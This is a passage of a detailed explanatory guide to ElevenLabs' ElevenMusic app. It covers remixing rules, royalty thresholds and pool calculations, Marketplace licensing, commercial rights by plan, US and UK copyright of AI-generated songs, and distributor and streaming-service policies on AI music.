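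Users can apparently remix any song published on the service. *ElevenMusic*, Product Hunt's listing for the relaunch, advertises genre and tempo remixes "on any track", and everything in Explore has a Remix button. In November, White described the material more narrowly, as tracks from "a community of independent artists".

ElevenLabs' announcements and help pages don't say whether artists opt in to remixing or can refuse it. The Product Hunt listing ends with an unanswered question about whether the original artist gets a share of a remix's royalties automatically or has to opt in.

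Suno and Udio have been clearer about whether artists can prevent remixes. According to Suno's *Remix FAQ's*, creators can turn remixing on or off for any of their songs at any time. Udio allows remixing by default, and its *Adjust what others can do with songs you create* describes a setting that lets only paying Pro subscribers restrict it song by song. Artists who want to control remixing should look for a similar setting on ElevenMusic before publishing, and assume that strangers can remix the song if there isn't one.

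ElevenLabs is just as vague about credit. It told the press in April that its music model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution, and community", but it hasn't said what appears on a remix's page. Suno shows the original next to each remix and links back to it, however many times people have remixed the song.

The clearest rule dates from 11 September 2026, when Mulliner announced that ElevenLabs blocks downloads of "tracks that reference other artists' songs". The announcement's only explanation is a heading, "Protecting the original creator". ElevenLabs probably blocks these downloads because it can count a remix's plays, take it down or link it to its source only while it stays on the service.

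ElevenLabs doesn't define "reference". The rule surely covers remixes made with the Remix button and probably covers songs made by uploading somebody else's recording to References. Artists who rework their own songs should be exempt, because the rule refers only to "other artists' songs". A song that merely sounds like another artist's because the user prompted for a similar style should also be exempt.

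The block is hard to reconcile with other ElevenLabs statements. In the same September announcement, Mulliner writes that "every track you make is yours to download and keep" and that users have rights to what they make on every plan. White's November comparison says users can remix songs, download their tracks and take them elsewhere, without mentioning the exception. White also says users can save a track straight to SoundCloud, but doesn't say whether this works for remixes. It would make little sense to block the download but allow the transfer.

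ElevenLabs lets people take remixes outside its service when someone has paid for a licence. On its separate Music Marketplace, buyers can download and remix a track as often as they like while they have a paid subscription, according to ElevenLabs' *What am I purchasing on Music Marketplace?*. Every remix keeps the restrictions of the original licence. ElevenMusic has no equivalent purchase that would let users take a remix outside the service.

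Users' rights vary by plan, and Mulliner refers users to ElevenMusic's terms of use for the details. Anyone using other people's material should check what the current terms allow them to do with uploaded recordings and other users' voices.

### Turning a folk song into drum and bass

A fan who finds a folk song by an independent singer in Explore can listen to it without an account. To remix it as drum and bass, a fast style of electronic dance music, the fan signs in, presses Remix and asks for something like "drum and bass, 174 BPM, fast breakbeat, deep bass". The remix should count as one of the fan's free songs for the day.

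If the folk song runs at 87 beats per minute, 174 is a good choice because it is double. A human producer could leave the singing at its original speed and add drums at twice that speed. Whether ElevenMusic does anything similar is unknown, and the fan's remix may have a different singer or tune.

The fan shouldn't name a favourite drum and bass act in the prompt. ElevenLabs' October music terms ban artists' names, and they may well cover the app because they apply to the music model "on its own or as a component of another ElevenLabs Service".

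Next, the fan publishes the remix. ElevenLabs said at the relaunch that people could publish "original tracks or remixes". The remix goes on a public page under the fan's artist name, which the fan chooses when first publishing a song. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether the folk singer is told about the remix, is named on the page, or can have it removed. A considerate fan could put the singer's name in the title, if the app allows it, and say that the song is a remix. Whether the fan or the singer can earn from the remix depends on the royalty rules.

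A fan can't download another person's song. Paying for Pro probably wouldn't help, since Mulliner mentions no exception for subscribers. The fan could record the song as it plays, but that wouldn't give them the right to release it.

To release a drum and bass version elsewhere, the fan would have to get stems and written permission from the singer for a conventional remix. If the singer made the original on ElevenMusic, they could also make the drum and bass version themselves and should then be able to download it.

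### The case for fan remixes

ElevenLabs argues that remixing helps a song last longer and reach more people, and that artists learn from what fans do with their music. Derek Cournoyer, the company's music strategy lead, called remixing "a new gateway into DJing" in Music Business Worldwide's report on the relaunch. Amy Stroup, who records as Danger Twins, liked being able to hear an idea take shape and "invite others in on the process". Hylton said the platform's design keeps ownership with artists and writers.

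Stroup and Hylton aren't neutral, since both worked on the album that ElevenLabs made for remixing. They also agreed to take part, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how a singer would feel after finding an unexpected drum and bass version of a personal song.

The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie makes a similar case. He lets fans on Suno change the lyrics and production of his original songs, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Gatie told Axios that AI has its faults but that artists should help make it good for music instead of "sitting on the sidelines complaining". Other artists can decline to take part through Suno's remix setting.

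The argument that remixes help artists reach more people depends on listeners going from the remix back to the original. An unknown singer could gain much more from a popular remix that links to the original song than from one that doesn't mention it. ElevenLabs hasn't published figures on how often people who hear a remix go on to play the original.

### Objections from artists

The main objection to remixing is that artists lose control of their songs. In a conventional remix, the artist chooses the producer, can hear the result before release and can forbid embarrassing uses. With a Remix button, anyone can put a song about a dead parent over a party beat in under a minute. LabelGrid, a distributor for independent artists, warns in its guide *AI music remix tools* that the platform "holds most of the levers" in Spotify's planned remix feature. It advises artists to find out whether they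 are opted in by default, whether their name stays with each new version, and how the platform splits the money.

ElevenLabs' download block only partly addresses the objection. The block makes it harder for an unwelcome remix to reach Spotify under someone else's name, but people can still hear the remix on ElevenMusic, where the artist's own followers are most likely to find it. An off switch like Suno's would address the objection much more directly.

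How much an artist minds losing control also depends on how they made the song. Someone who generated a track in ten minutes from keywords may not mind a stranger remixing it, but a songwriter who spent months on the lyrics has more reason to object. ElevenMusic invites both to publish their songs.

Other planned remixing services will require artists' consent. Spotify plans to let paying subscribers remix only songs by "participating artists", according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*, a radio discussion. ElevenLabs is developing a separate platform with Universal, whose artists will have to opt in before fans can use their songs, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). ElevenLabs hasn't clearly said whether independent artists on ElevenMusic have the same choice.

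Fan remixing doesn't require generative AI either. *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a feature from the streaming service Deezer that lets fans alter songs with in-app tools if the artist consents. The feature pays royalties every time someone streams the result. Fans can't do as much with these tools as with a model that can generate a new performance of the song in another genre, but it's much easier to tell whose recording they are hearing.

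Another worry is that a flood of remixes could bury the original. Under the Unchained Music licence, each permission covers one remix, but on ElevenMusic, 100 free users could use their five songs a day to make 500 versions of the same song. Major labels have a related concern about AI music in general. ArtistDirect reported that Universal and others had jointly appealed to keep AI "slop" off global charts.

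Supporters could reply that most of those versions would get hardly any plays, and that a song people want to remix 500 times doesn't lack attention. This seems right for a hit. But if a little-known singer's song has only 200 plays, a single remix that does well in the charts could become the version people know, and the singer would then depend almost entirely on how ElevenMusic credits the original.

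## Publishing a song and earning from it

To publish a finished song, the user presses Publish in Studio. The first time, the app asks for an artist name, a short biography and a picture, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *You can now earn from AI music legally*, a newsletter issue from the day of the relaunch. The song then appears in Explore and on the user's public artist page, which also holds any later songs. Free accounts can publish too, and users don't need a distributor because the song stays on ElevenMusic.

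Publishing a song doesn't mean that it earns anything. In a footnote to the April announcement, ElevenLabs said that earnings depend on "listener engagement, eligibility thresholds, and platform revenue", and referred creators to its Creator Royalty Terms for details. The announcement gave no numbers. Wieduwilt lists three conditions:

- a Pro subscription
- 11,000 lifetime streams on ElevenMusic
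- 50 followers

A screenshot in Wieduwilt's guide shows the same three goals in an app window, including 11,000 streams. The relaunch-day newsletter also listed these thresholds, but it isn't an independent source, because Wieduwilt, an ElevenLabs partner, wrote it too, and ElevenMusic sponsored the issue. The thresholds are probably right for that time, since a partner has little reason to invent an obstacle. The accompanying reassurance that the stream threshold filters out "spam, not effort" deserves more caution.

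The numbers date from spring 2026, and ElevenLabs may have changed them since. In June the company listed royalties among the benefits of Pro. In November, White described how users could publish, share and download their songs but didn't mention earnings. That is weak evidence of a change, since White was comparing two products and not explaining royalties. Anyone who wants Pro mainly for the income should check the current Creator Royalty Terms and the goals shown in the app before paying.

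### How long it takes to qualify

The 11,000 streams appear to be a total for all of an artist's songs. An artist who gets 100 plays a day would need 110 days to reach that total. An artist who subscribed to Pro on the first day would make four monthly payments, or $39.96, before earning anything.

| Plays a day, all songs together | Days to reach 11,000 | Cost of Pro until then, paid monthly |
|---|---|---|
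| 10 | 1,100 | $369.63 |
| 25 | 440 | $149.85 |
| 100 | 110 | $39.96 |
| 500 | 22 | $9.99 |

Artists who only want the royalties can avoid most of this cost by not paying for Pro at first. Wieduwilt recommends building an audience on the free plan and upgrading once people are streaming the songs, which implies that plays on a free account count towards the total.

Artists probably earn nothing from their first 11,000 streams, even after they qualify. Wieduwilt writes that payouts "activate" when all three conditions are met and doesn't mention payment for earlier streams.

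### How a royalty pool works

Wieduwilt describes the payment both as "per stream" and as a share of all streams on the platform. Artists could work out their income from their own plays if each stream had a fixed price, but under a share, the value of a play also depends on how much money there is to divide and how often people play everyone else's songs. A share fits better with ElevenLabs' statement that earnings depend on platform revenue.

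Services that pay by share start with a royalty pool, a sum of money set aside for a period such as a month, and divide it like this:

**artist's payment = pool × (artist's streams ÷ all eligible streams)**

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the price of Pro. Suppose 10,000 people pay $9.99 a month for Pro, which brings in about $100,000, and ElevenLabs puts $20,000 of it into the pool. Users play songs 10 million times that month, and 4 million of those plays are of songs by artists who meet the conditions. An artist with 100 plays a day has 3,000 in a 30-day month, or 0.075% of the eligible plays. The artist receives $15, or half a cent per play, which leaves $5.01 after the Pro fee.

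If ElevenLabs instead divides by all 10 million streams, including those of artists who don't qualify, the same artist has a share of 0.03% and gets $6, which doesn't cover the fee. Wieduwilt's phrase, "total platform streams", could mean all streams or only those of qualifying artists.

An artist's payment can also fall while their own streams stay the same. If the total number of eligible streams doubles to 8 million and the pool stays at $20,000, the $15 payment drops to $7.50, which is less than the subscription costs.

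Listening is free, and Pro subscriptions are the only source of income for ElevenMusic that ElevenLabs has described. Only Pro subscribers can earn, so unless the company adds money from elsewhere, subscribers as a group must get back less than they pay. In the example, they pay an average of $9.99 each and get back $2. A few popular artists could profit, but most subscribers would be paying for those artists' royalties.

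PYMNTS noted in May that ElevenLabs hadn't disclosed the payout structure. An artist estimating their income would need to know the size of the pool, the percentage of revenue that goes into it, and how often ElevenLabs pays. It would also help to know whether all plays count equally. On Spotify, streams from Premium subscribers add more to the pool than streams from free users, which earn only advertising money.

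### Who earns when someone plays a remix

ElevenLabs has suggested that both the original artist and the remixer can earn from a remix. At the relaunch, it said that artists could earn from remixes as well as originals, which covers the remixer. In June, it told users that they could publish their own work and "earn when others listen to or remix it", which covers the original artist. ElevenLabs did not explain in either announcement how the money is split, and the June wording does not make clear whether the original artist earns once, when someone makes the remix, or every time someone plays the remix.

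The difference could be large. Suppose the drum and bass version of the folk song gets 2,000 plays in a month, worth $10 at the invented rate of half a cent per play. The fan might get all $10, while the singer earns only a tiny amount for the one remix. They might instead get $5 each. Or ElevenLabs might count every play in full for both of them, and then each would get about $10 and all the other artists slightly less.

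The fan in the example has a free account and can't earn. If the singer has qualified to earn, ElevenLabs could pay the singer the whole amount, pay only the singer's part, or pay nothing because the remix belongs to an ineligible account. Plays of the remix might or might not count towards the singer's own 11,000 streams.

The rule also affects what people will publish. If remixers keep all the earnings, they have a reason to remix whatever is already popular, and the original artists could lose listeners to them. Fans can remix only for fun if the original artists keep everything. An even split would give both sides a reason to take part, though a singer with a co-writer might have to share their half of a small sum.

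The download block that Mulliner announced in September prevents remixers from making up for a poor split of the earnings by selling the track elsewhere. Singers who don't want strangers to earn from their song may want to look for the remix rule in the Creator Royalty Terms before publishing.

ElevenLabs has said equally little about payment on the remix platform it is developing with Universal. It says artists and songwriters should "share in the value created", but gave no rates when it announced the agreement.

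### Selling licences on the Music Marketplace

ElevenLabs also runs the Music Marketplace, part of ElevenCreative, which pays people for sales of their songs rather than for plays. People can publish songs they have generated there, and others can buy a licence to use them in videos, adverts or live events. ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative have separate accounts, so publishing a song in one presumably doesn't list it in the other.

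ElevenLabs says in *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?* that creators start at 25% of the purchase price and that this share will rise over time for active users. Fees and taxes may reduce the amount. The company hadn't published a percentage for creators when the marketplace opened on 19 March 2026, according to The AI Musicpreneur. Creators can upload at most five tracks a day.

If a licence cost $20 (another invented figure), the creator would get $5 before deductions. At half a cent a play, the song would need 1,000 plays on ElevenMusic to earn the same amount. ElevenLabs describes no minimum number of streams or followers for marketplace sellers, so a creator with no audience could in principle earn money from their first sale.

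Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11M to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* reported in March that creators would earn each time a paid subscriber remixed or licensed a track. ElevenLabs' documentation page *Music Marketplace* describes less generous terms, under which the creator earns a portion of each purchase and the buyer can then make any number of remixes while subscribed. A buyer who makes 30 remixes therefore pays the creator only once. It is unclear who gets the money from remixes on ElevenMusic, whereas on the Marketplace it is clear.

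Sellers have little control over the terms. Under ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), the company sets the price of each song, can change how it calculates the seller's reward, and doesn't guarantee any sales. Sellers also give up any claim to further royalties, so if a buyer uses a song in a successful advert, the seller still gets only a portion of the original licence fee. A seller can withdraw a song from sale at any time, but earlier buyers can keep using it.

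### Spotify's threshold

Spotify has a minimum too, but applies it to each song. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, since April 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to share in the royalty pool for recordings. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that people can't aim for it.

Whether this is easier to meet than ElevenMusic's threshold depends on how an artist's plays are spread across songs. An artist with one song that gets 1,500 plays a year would qualify on Spotify within the first year, as long as enough different people were listening, but would take more than seven years to reach 11,000 plays on ElevenMusic. An artist with 20 songs that each get 600 plays a year, or 12,000 in total, would pass ElevenMusic's stream threshold in 11 months but earn nothing on Spotify, because no single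 song reaches 1,000 plays in a year.

Artists can also lose eligibility on Spotify, which counts only the past 12 months. ElevenMusic uses a lifetime total, so an artist who reaches the threshold should stay above it unless ElevenLabs raises it. However, ElevenMusic artists have to keep paying for Pro.

Streams from before a song qualifies earn nothing on Spotify either. *Frequently Asked Question*, a help page from the distributor Alveda Music, gives the example of a track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second. The track passes 1,000 streams in the second month and earns only from that month's 500.

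Such thresholds are common but not universal. TuneCore's *Streaming Royalty Payouts, Explained* says that Deezer requires 1,000 streams and 500 different listeners, while Apple Music and Tidal have no threshold.

### The $11 million paid to voice creators

ElevenLabs cites the $11 million it has paid to creators in support of its plans for music. Music Business Worldwide explained in March that this money went to people who put an AI copy of their voice in the company's Voice Library and earned each time a paying subscriber used it, so none of it was for music. The payments do show that ElevenLabs can run a payment system, and Wieduwilt points out that the tax forms and payout tools already exist.

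The $11 million total doesn't show much about what a musician might earn, because ElevenLabs didn't say how many people shared it or how unequally. If 1,000 people did, the average was $11,000, and if 10,000 did, it was $1,100. Either way, the owners of a few popular voices could have received most of the money.

A paying customer who likes a voice in the Voice Library may use it to narrate a whole series of videos, and each use earns the voice's owner money. Most people who play a song on ElevenMusic, however, may be paying nothing. The Music Marketplace is more like the Voice Library, because its buyers are paying subscribers who need music for a project.

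The money also has to be divided among much more music, so even a large total can leave little for each song. Split evenly across the 14 million tracks people had made with the model by March, the same $11 million would have come to about 79 cents each. Most of those tracks probably never went on sale, so this isn't a forecast.

Mati Staniszewski, the company's chief executive, was trying to attract sellers when he predicted at the marketplace's launch that "we think the earning potential for musicians is just as significant". ElevenLabs has not announced how much musicians have earned since then on the marketplace or ElevenMusic.

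### Fake streams, few listeners and changing rules

Any service that pays by share of streams gives people a reason to fake them. One account playing a one-minute song around the clock would produce 1,440 plays a day and reach 11,000 within eight days, if ElevenLabs counted them all, but it hasn't said what counts as a stream. Someone could get the 50 followers by opening 50 free accounts. The thresholds would therefore slow down a determined cheat but not stop one, so ElevenLabs would also need to detect fake plays. Spotify and Deezer guard against repeat plays from one account by requiring a minimum number of different listeners. ElevenLabs may have similar private checks.

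Undetected fraud reduces what honest artists earn. If someone added a million fake streams to the 4 million in the earlier example, they would collect $4,000 of the $20,000 pool, and the artist with 3,000 plays would get $12 instead of $15. Generating many songs makes this fraud easier to hide. A Pro subscriber with 400 songs could spread the million plays across them at 2,500 each, which looks much less suspicious than one unknown song with a million plays.

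For most artists, a shortage of listeners is a more likely problem than fraud. For each of the 4,000 artists that ElevenLabs counted at the relaunch to reach 11,000 streams, users would have to play their songs 44 million times. If the app had 100,000 regular listeners, that would be 440 plays per listener, not counting plays of songs by artists who have joined since. ElevenLabs hasn't said how many artists have qualified.

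ElevenLabs can also change the rules, for example by raising the threshold, before an artist qualifies for royalties. In its October music terms, the company promises 30 days' notice of most changes that materially reduce users' rights, but this may not cover royalties on ElevenMusic. Even if it does, a higher threshold could take effect before an artist reached the old one, since an artist with 100 plays a day needs 110 days to qualify.

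On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that songs made entirely by AI would no longer earn a share of subscription money, though they can still earn from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*). Musicians who use AI only to help them write or produce still earn from both. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, said that "low-effort music" had been taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant. The change followed months of lobbying by music executives, who want Spotify to do the same.

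ElevenLabs is unlikely to copy that rule, since every song on ElevenMusic uses its model. But it could raise the thresholds or pay less for some kinds of track if too many songs are published, so an artist who subscribes for the royalties is safer paying monthly. The monthly plan costs $2 a month more than the annual one, but the artist can cancel as soon as the royalties no longer cover the fee.

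## Using a song outside the app

Many people want a song for something other than ElevenMusic, such as a YouTube video, an advert or a release on Spotify. Before using it, they should check:

- which plan they had when they made the song
- whether the song is original or a remix
- whether they have to credit ElevenMusic
- whether their plan covers the intended use
- what the receiving platform requires

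ElevenLabs sets the rules for using a song outside the app, except for those set by the platform receiving it. A user can have permission to use a song without holding a copyright that would let them stop others from using it.

### Downloading the file

Distributors generally want lossless files, and free users have been able to download five a day since 11 September 2026. The limit is a small nuisance for large projects, since a 12-song album would take three days to download.

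In *Download ElevenMusic (free) for iOS and Web App*, a Gizmodo guide from 20 October, Roques (2026) writes that Pro removes the download limit. That contradicts Mulliner, who gave a limit of 400 a month in September. ElevenLabs may have lifted the limit in between, or Roques may have been describing it loosely. Few subscribers are likely to need more than 400 anyway.

Free users can now separate some tracks into stems too, according to Roques. In June, this was another Pro benefit. With stems, video editors can keep the instruments and mute the singing while somebody is talking.

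ElevenCreative has much tighter limits on downloads. Under the October 2026 music terms, free accounts still can't download any music. Lossless files are available from the Pro plan up. This plan is a different subscription from ElevenMusic Pro, so "Pro" on its own can mean either one.

Remixes of other artists' songs are the exception in ElevenMusic, since ElevenLabs blocks their download on every plan.

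### Credit, streaming and the plan at the time

According to Roques, free users can use their ElevenMusic songs commercially if they credit ElevenMusic. For a YouTube video, a line such as "Made with ElevenMusic" in the description should be enough. Roques adds that a paid subscription lets users release their original tracks on Spotify, Apple Music and similar services and earn money there, so users would need Pro to release a song on those services.

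ElevenLabs' own statements only partly support this. Mulliner mentions neither rule, but the company's October music terms set similar ones for ElevenLabs accounts, requiring a credit only on the free plan and barring streaming releases on the two cheapest plans. Roques is therefore probably right, but ElevenMusic's terms of use, not a download guide, bind the user. It's worth checking those terms on the day of release and saving a copy.

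It's unclear how the rule applies to the SoundCloud button. White describes the button as a feature of ElevenMusic without limiting it to Pro, but ElevenLabs' documentation page for the Music Marketplace counts SoundCloud as a music streaming platform, alongside Spotify and Apple Music. Either the button works only for Pro subscribers, or ElevenLabs makes an exception for SoundCloud. The button doesn't imply that a free user may release the same song on Spotify.

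Mulliner writes that a user's rights to a track begin when they create it and continue after they cancel or downgrade Pro. Someone could therefore subscribe for a month, make an album, release it and cancel.

Mulliner doesn't say whether a song made on a free account gains streaming rights when its maker subscribes to Pro. For ElevenLabs accounts, the October terms do extend the better plan's rights to everything already in the account. But after a downgrade, they make songs subject to "the plan in effect when that Output was created", so an old song could lose its new rights when the subscription ends. The November 2025 terms avoided this problem with a sentence that treated older songs as if the user had made them on the better plan, but ElevenLabs left it out of the October version.

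The simplest precaution is to subscribe to Pro before making a song for release, because a user can't simply remake a song from the free plan on Pro.

### Could customers really use the 2025 model's music commercially?

When the model came out in August 2025, ElevenLabs (2025) limited the free plan to personal and non-commercial purposes in its terms. Paying customers could use their music commercially, but those on plans from Starter to Scale needed written approval for film and television. Tom's Guide's *ElevenLabs reveals AI music generator* called the model "completely free to use commercially" and gave YouTube videos, movies and advertising as examples, which was wrong for free accounts.

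In November, ElevenLabs published more detailed rules, with a table of rights for each plan. Most commercial uses required the more expensive plans. A Starter customer could post a song on social media but couldn't use it in a podcast or release it on Spotify. Online advertising required Scale, the fifth of seven plans. No plan sold on the website covered film or television.

Songs made with the 2025 model could be used commercially only in limited ways. A musician on the Creator plan could release a song and collect royalties, but couldn't use it in a paid advert or a client's video.

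ElevenLabs has since loosened most of these restrictions. The table compares the November 2025 and October 2026 terms, which cover ElevenLabs accounts rather than ElevenMusic subscriptions. "Self-serve" means any plan below Enterprise.

| Use | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid social media posts | Starter and above | Every plan |
| Unsponsored podcasts | Pro and above | Every plan |
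| Small independent games | Pro and above | Every plan |
| Online adverts | Scale and above | Every plan |
| CDs and other physical copies | No self-serve plan | Every plan |
| Release on streaming services | Creator and above | Creator and above |
| Film and television | No self-serve plan | No self-serve plan |
| Credit to ElevenLabs | Every self-serve plan | Free plan only |

ElevenLabs' free plan now includes commercial rights, but they are of limited use because free accounts still can't download music. ElevenMusic's free plan includes both commercial rights and downloads. The monthly generation limit on the paid Creator plan fell from 250 minutes to 62, or about 20 three-minute songs.

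The rules are also confusing because a search can easily turn up outdated versions. In March 2026, ElevenLabs' help page *Can I publish the content I generate on the platform?* still ruled out any commercial use on the free plan.

### Adverts, games and films

White's advice to use ElevenCreative for adverts and games also makes sense legally. ElevenCreative's published terms cover both, so a business that needs to prove it had permission can do so more easily.

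The plans open to a business also depend on its size. ElevenLabs reserves Free, Starter, Creator and Pro for individuals. Scale is open to organisations with fewer than 10 employees, and Business to those with fewer than 50. A bakery with 12 employees that wants music for an online advert therefore needs the Business plan, even though online adverts are listed in the table as allowed on every plan. If it signs up for Creator instead, ElevenLabs can suspend the account and the bakery may lose its music.

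Using a song in a television or radio advert requires the full Enterprise Music plan, which has no listed price. The cheaper Enterprise plan, Enterprise Music Lite, doesn't cover film, television, radio or larger games.

ElevenLabs counts a game as small and independent if it has earned less than $500,000 since its release and its developer or publisher earned less than $1 million from all games in the last financial year, after store fees and refunds. If earnings exceed either limit, the developer has 60 days to move to a plan for larger games. A developer who doesn't move in that time must remove the music from new copies, but not from those already sold.

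ElevenLabs doesn't define film, television or radio. A 20-minute documentary on YouTube could count as either a film or an ordinary online video, and a drama made for a streaming service is similarly hard to classify. Producers of such work would be safer getting a written answer from ElevenLabs, because replacing the music in a finished film is expensive.

The terms also forbid customers from building a music library, meaning a collection that other people can license or download for their own projects. Customers can put a song in a video, but they can't offer a collection of songs to video editors as stock music. They can also store songs privately, and release them on streaming services if their plan allows it.

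ElevenLabs also requires customers to review each song for possible infringement before publishing it. If the chorus sounds familiar, it's sensible to play it to a few people or run it through a song-recognition app. Neither test is conclusive, and recognition apps mainly match recordings, so they can miss a copied tune.

### Who owns a generated song in the United States

A contract with ElevenLabs gives permission to use a song, but copyright law determines who owns it. ElevenLabs says that, between the company and the customer, the customer keeps all rights in the music. This stops ElevenLabs from claiming the song, but it can't create a copyright if the law doesn't provide one. The same limit applies to Mulliner's statement that users "have rights" to their tracks.

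US copyright law requires a human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register an image with an AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling didn't settle how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler's application named no human author.

Prompts alone generally aren't enough for copyright protection, the US Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report, because they convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the model determines how those ideas are expressed. The Office said entering more prompts doesn't help, because the user is in effect generating new results and keeping one they like. In 2023 the Office refused to register a prize-winning image that the artist Jason Allen made with Midjourney, an image generator, even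 though Allen reported using at least 624 prompts. Allen has challenged the refusal in court.

Critics of this position point out that other artists also leave much to chance. Photographers don't design the landscape, and the painter Jackson Pollock couldn't determine where every drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours, built up the layers and moved the paint by hand, and that the test is how much a person controls the expression, not whether they can predict it. It added that its conclusion could change if future tools gave users more control through prompts.

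For the slow country song about a lost dog, the result depends on how the user made it.

A version made from keywords alone probably has no US copyright, so the user who made it probably can't sue for infringement if a stranger copies it from Spotify and reuploads it.

If the user wrote the lyrics, they would have a claim against someone who copies the whole recording, because that person has copied the lyrics too. Someone who removes the vocals and uses only the pedal steel and drums probably wouldn't infringe anything. The same reasoning should apply to a melody the user composed and uploaded, as long as listeners can still recognise it in the finished song. The Office accepts that copyright in a person's own work continues when that work is perceptible in the AI's output.

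It is harder to say whether copyright protects a song edited section by section in Composer. The Copyright Office distinguishes prompts from tools that let a user select and place individual elements, and says the results must be judged case by case. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker created by inpainting one area after another. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces but not the pieces themselves.

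By analogy, a user who generates many takes, chooses a verse from one and a chorus from another, and puts them in an original order may own that arrangement. The protection would be thin, because someone else could still copy the chorus on its own. Only regenerating one weak verse, or picking the best of the four songs that Pro returns for a prompt, probably isn't enough.

People who plan to rely on such a claim should keep their drafts, discarded takes and original lyrics. Anyone who registers a song with the Copyright Office has to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and leave it out of the claim. An applicant who knowingly hides it can lose the registration.

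### The different rule in the United Kingdom

The UK has protected some works without a human author since 1988. Under section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated musical work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for creating it. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. A song generated from a prompt could therefore have copyright in the UK but not in the US.

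It's less clear who made the arrangements for creating the song. The user wrote the prompt, but ElevenLabs trained the model and runs the computers. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court decided that the programmer, rather than the player, was the author of the images on the screen. The player had contributed no artistic skill. But someone who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than that player did, and ElevenLabs' terms leave any rights with the customer.

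To be protected, a musical work also has to be original, and courts now usually look for the author's own creative choices. That test makes little sense for a work that by definition has no human author. The recording is easier to protect, since UK law doesn't require sound recordings to be original, only that they aren't copies of earlier ones. The producer, meaning whoever arranged for the recording to be made, owns it.

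A British user thus has a better claim than an American one, especially to the master recording, but no court has tested such a claim for an AI-generated song. In December 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works, so building a business on that claim would be unwise.

### What it means not to own a song

Many people, such as a travel vlogger who wants background music for a video, need permission to use a song but don't need to own it.

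Ownership matters to anyone who has promised exclusivity. A company that pays for a jingle usually expects that its competitors can't use it, but a freelancer who generated the jingle from a prompt can't guarantee that under US law. The freelancer should tell the client this before signing a contract that transfers "all copyright" in the music.

YouTube's Content ID, which finds copies of a song in other people's videos, is available only to people with exclusive rights to what they submit. Someone whose song was made entirely from prompts would find it hard to prove they have those rights. In October 2025 ASCAP, BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters, said they would register partly AI-generated songs but not entirely AI-generated ones. A user who writes the lyrics could therefore earn royalties as well as hold a copyright.

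On ElevenLabs' own Marketplace, people can sell permission to use a song without having a clear copyright in it. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* describes three types of licence, for social media, paid marketing and offline use. According to ElevenLabs' documentation, buyers can't release the music on streaming services or claim to own it. Someone who wants a song for Spotify therefore has to make it themselves rather than buy it there.

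### What distributors accept

A song released on Spotify or Apple Music must first meet the distributor's rules, which increasingly cover the tool used to make the song as well as the song itself. In April 2026, the French music company Believe and its distribution service TuneCore announced that they would block tracks from unlicensed AI generators. Tracks made with ElevenMusic should be allowed, since Believe has a licensing deal with ElevenLabs.

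Distributors may still reject a song made with a licensed tool. Dynamoi's *What is AI music distribution* lists TuneCore as rejecting entirely AI-generated songs and CD Baby as requiring human authorship. It lists DistroKid, RouteNote, UnitedMasters, LANDR and Symphonic as accepting AI music, though some require the artist to disclose it or have commercial rights. Dynamoi sells music marketing and its list isn't an official source, so artists should confirm the policy with the distributor. If the list is right, TuneCore could accept the dog song with the user's own lyrics and reject the version made from keywords.

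The smaller music app Rapchat, for example, requires artists to declare whether they used AI for any part of a track, such as the beat, vocals or lyrics, and to choose the tool from a list, according to its *Sharing AI Source for Distro Releases*. Rapchat adds the answers to the song's metadata, the information that travels with the file. It allows only tools whose makers have publicly disclosed how they trained their models.

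The plan and the date can matter as much as the tool. LabelGrid's *AI Tool Commercial Rights* explains that the distributor will consider songs from Udio, which has since stopped exports, only if the artist can show that they made and downloaded them before the cutoff on a paid plan. An ElevenMusic user may face similar questions if the rules change again. It would help to have:

- the receipt for the Pro subscription
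- the date when they made the song
- a copy of the terms from that day
- the prompt and any lyrics they wrote

Artists should answer the distributor's questions honestly, even if the song would probably pass as human-made. A false declaration can get the song removed, and possibly everything else on the account.

### How streaming services label AI songs

ElevenLabs makes users responsible for following each platform's rules on labelling AI music. The company may mark a song as AI-generated, but says this doesn't count as the user's disclosure. Some platforms rely on artists to disclose AI, some look for it themselves and some refuse it.

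Spotify relies mainly on artists to disclose their use of AI. In September 2025 it backed an industry standard that lets them state in a song's credits whether they used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the production. Spotify said it wouldn't promote a song less because of such a credit. It removes unauthorised imitations of a singer's voice and filters out spam such as mass uploads and near-identical tracks. A Pro subscriber who released all 400 of a month's songs at once could trigger that filter even if the credits fully disclosed the use of AI. Apple Music introduced tags in March 2026 that labels and distributors can use to flag AI in the recording, the composition, the artwork or the video.

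Since June 2025, Deezer has used its own detector to tag albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks, and it leaves those tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. People can still find the songs by searching, but a new artist without followers would lose the main way to reach new listeners. Deezer named Suno and Udio as generators the detector could recognise, so ElevenMusic songs may be harder for it to spot. It is still worth declaring that a song is AI-generated, because Deezer can train the detector on more generators later.

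Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned music made wholly or substantially with AI since January 2026. The ban covers a typical ElevenMusic song, whichever plan its maker was on.

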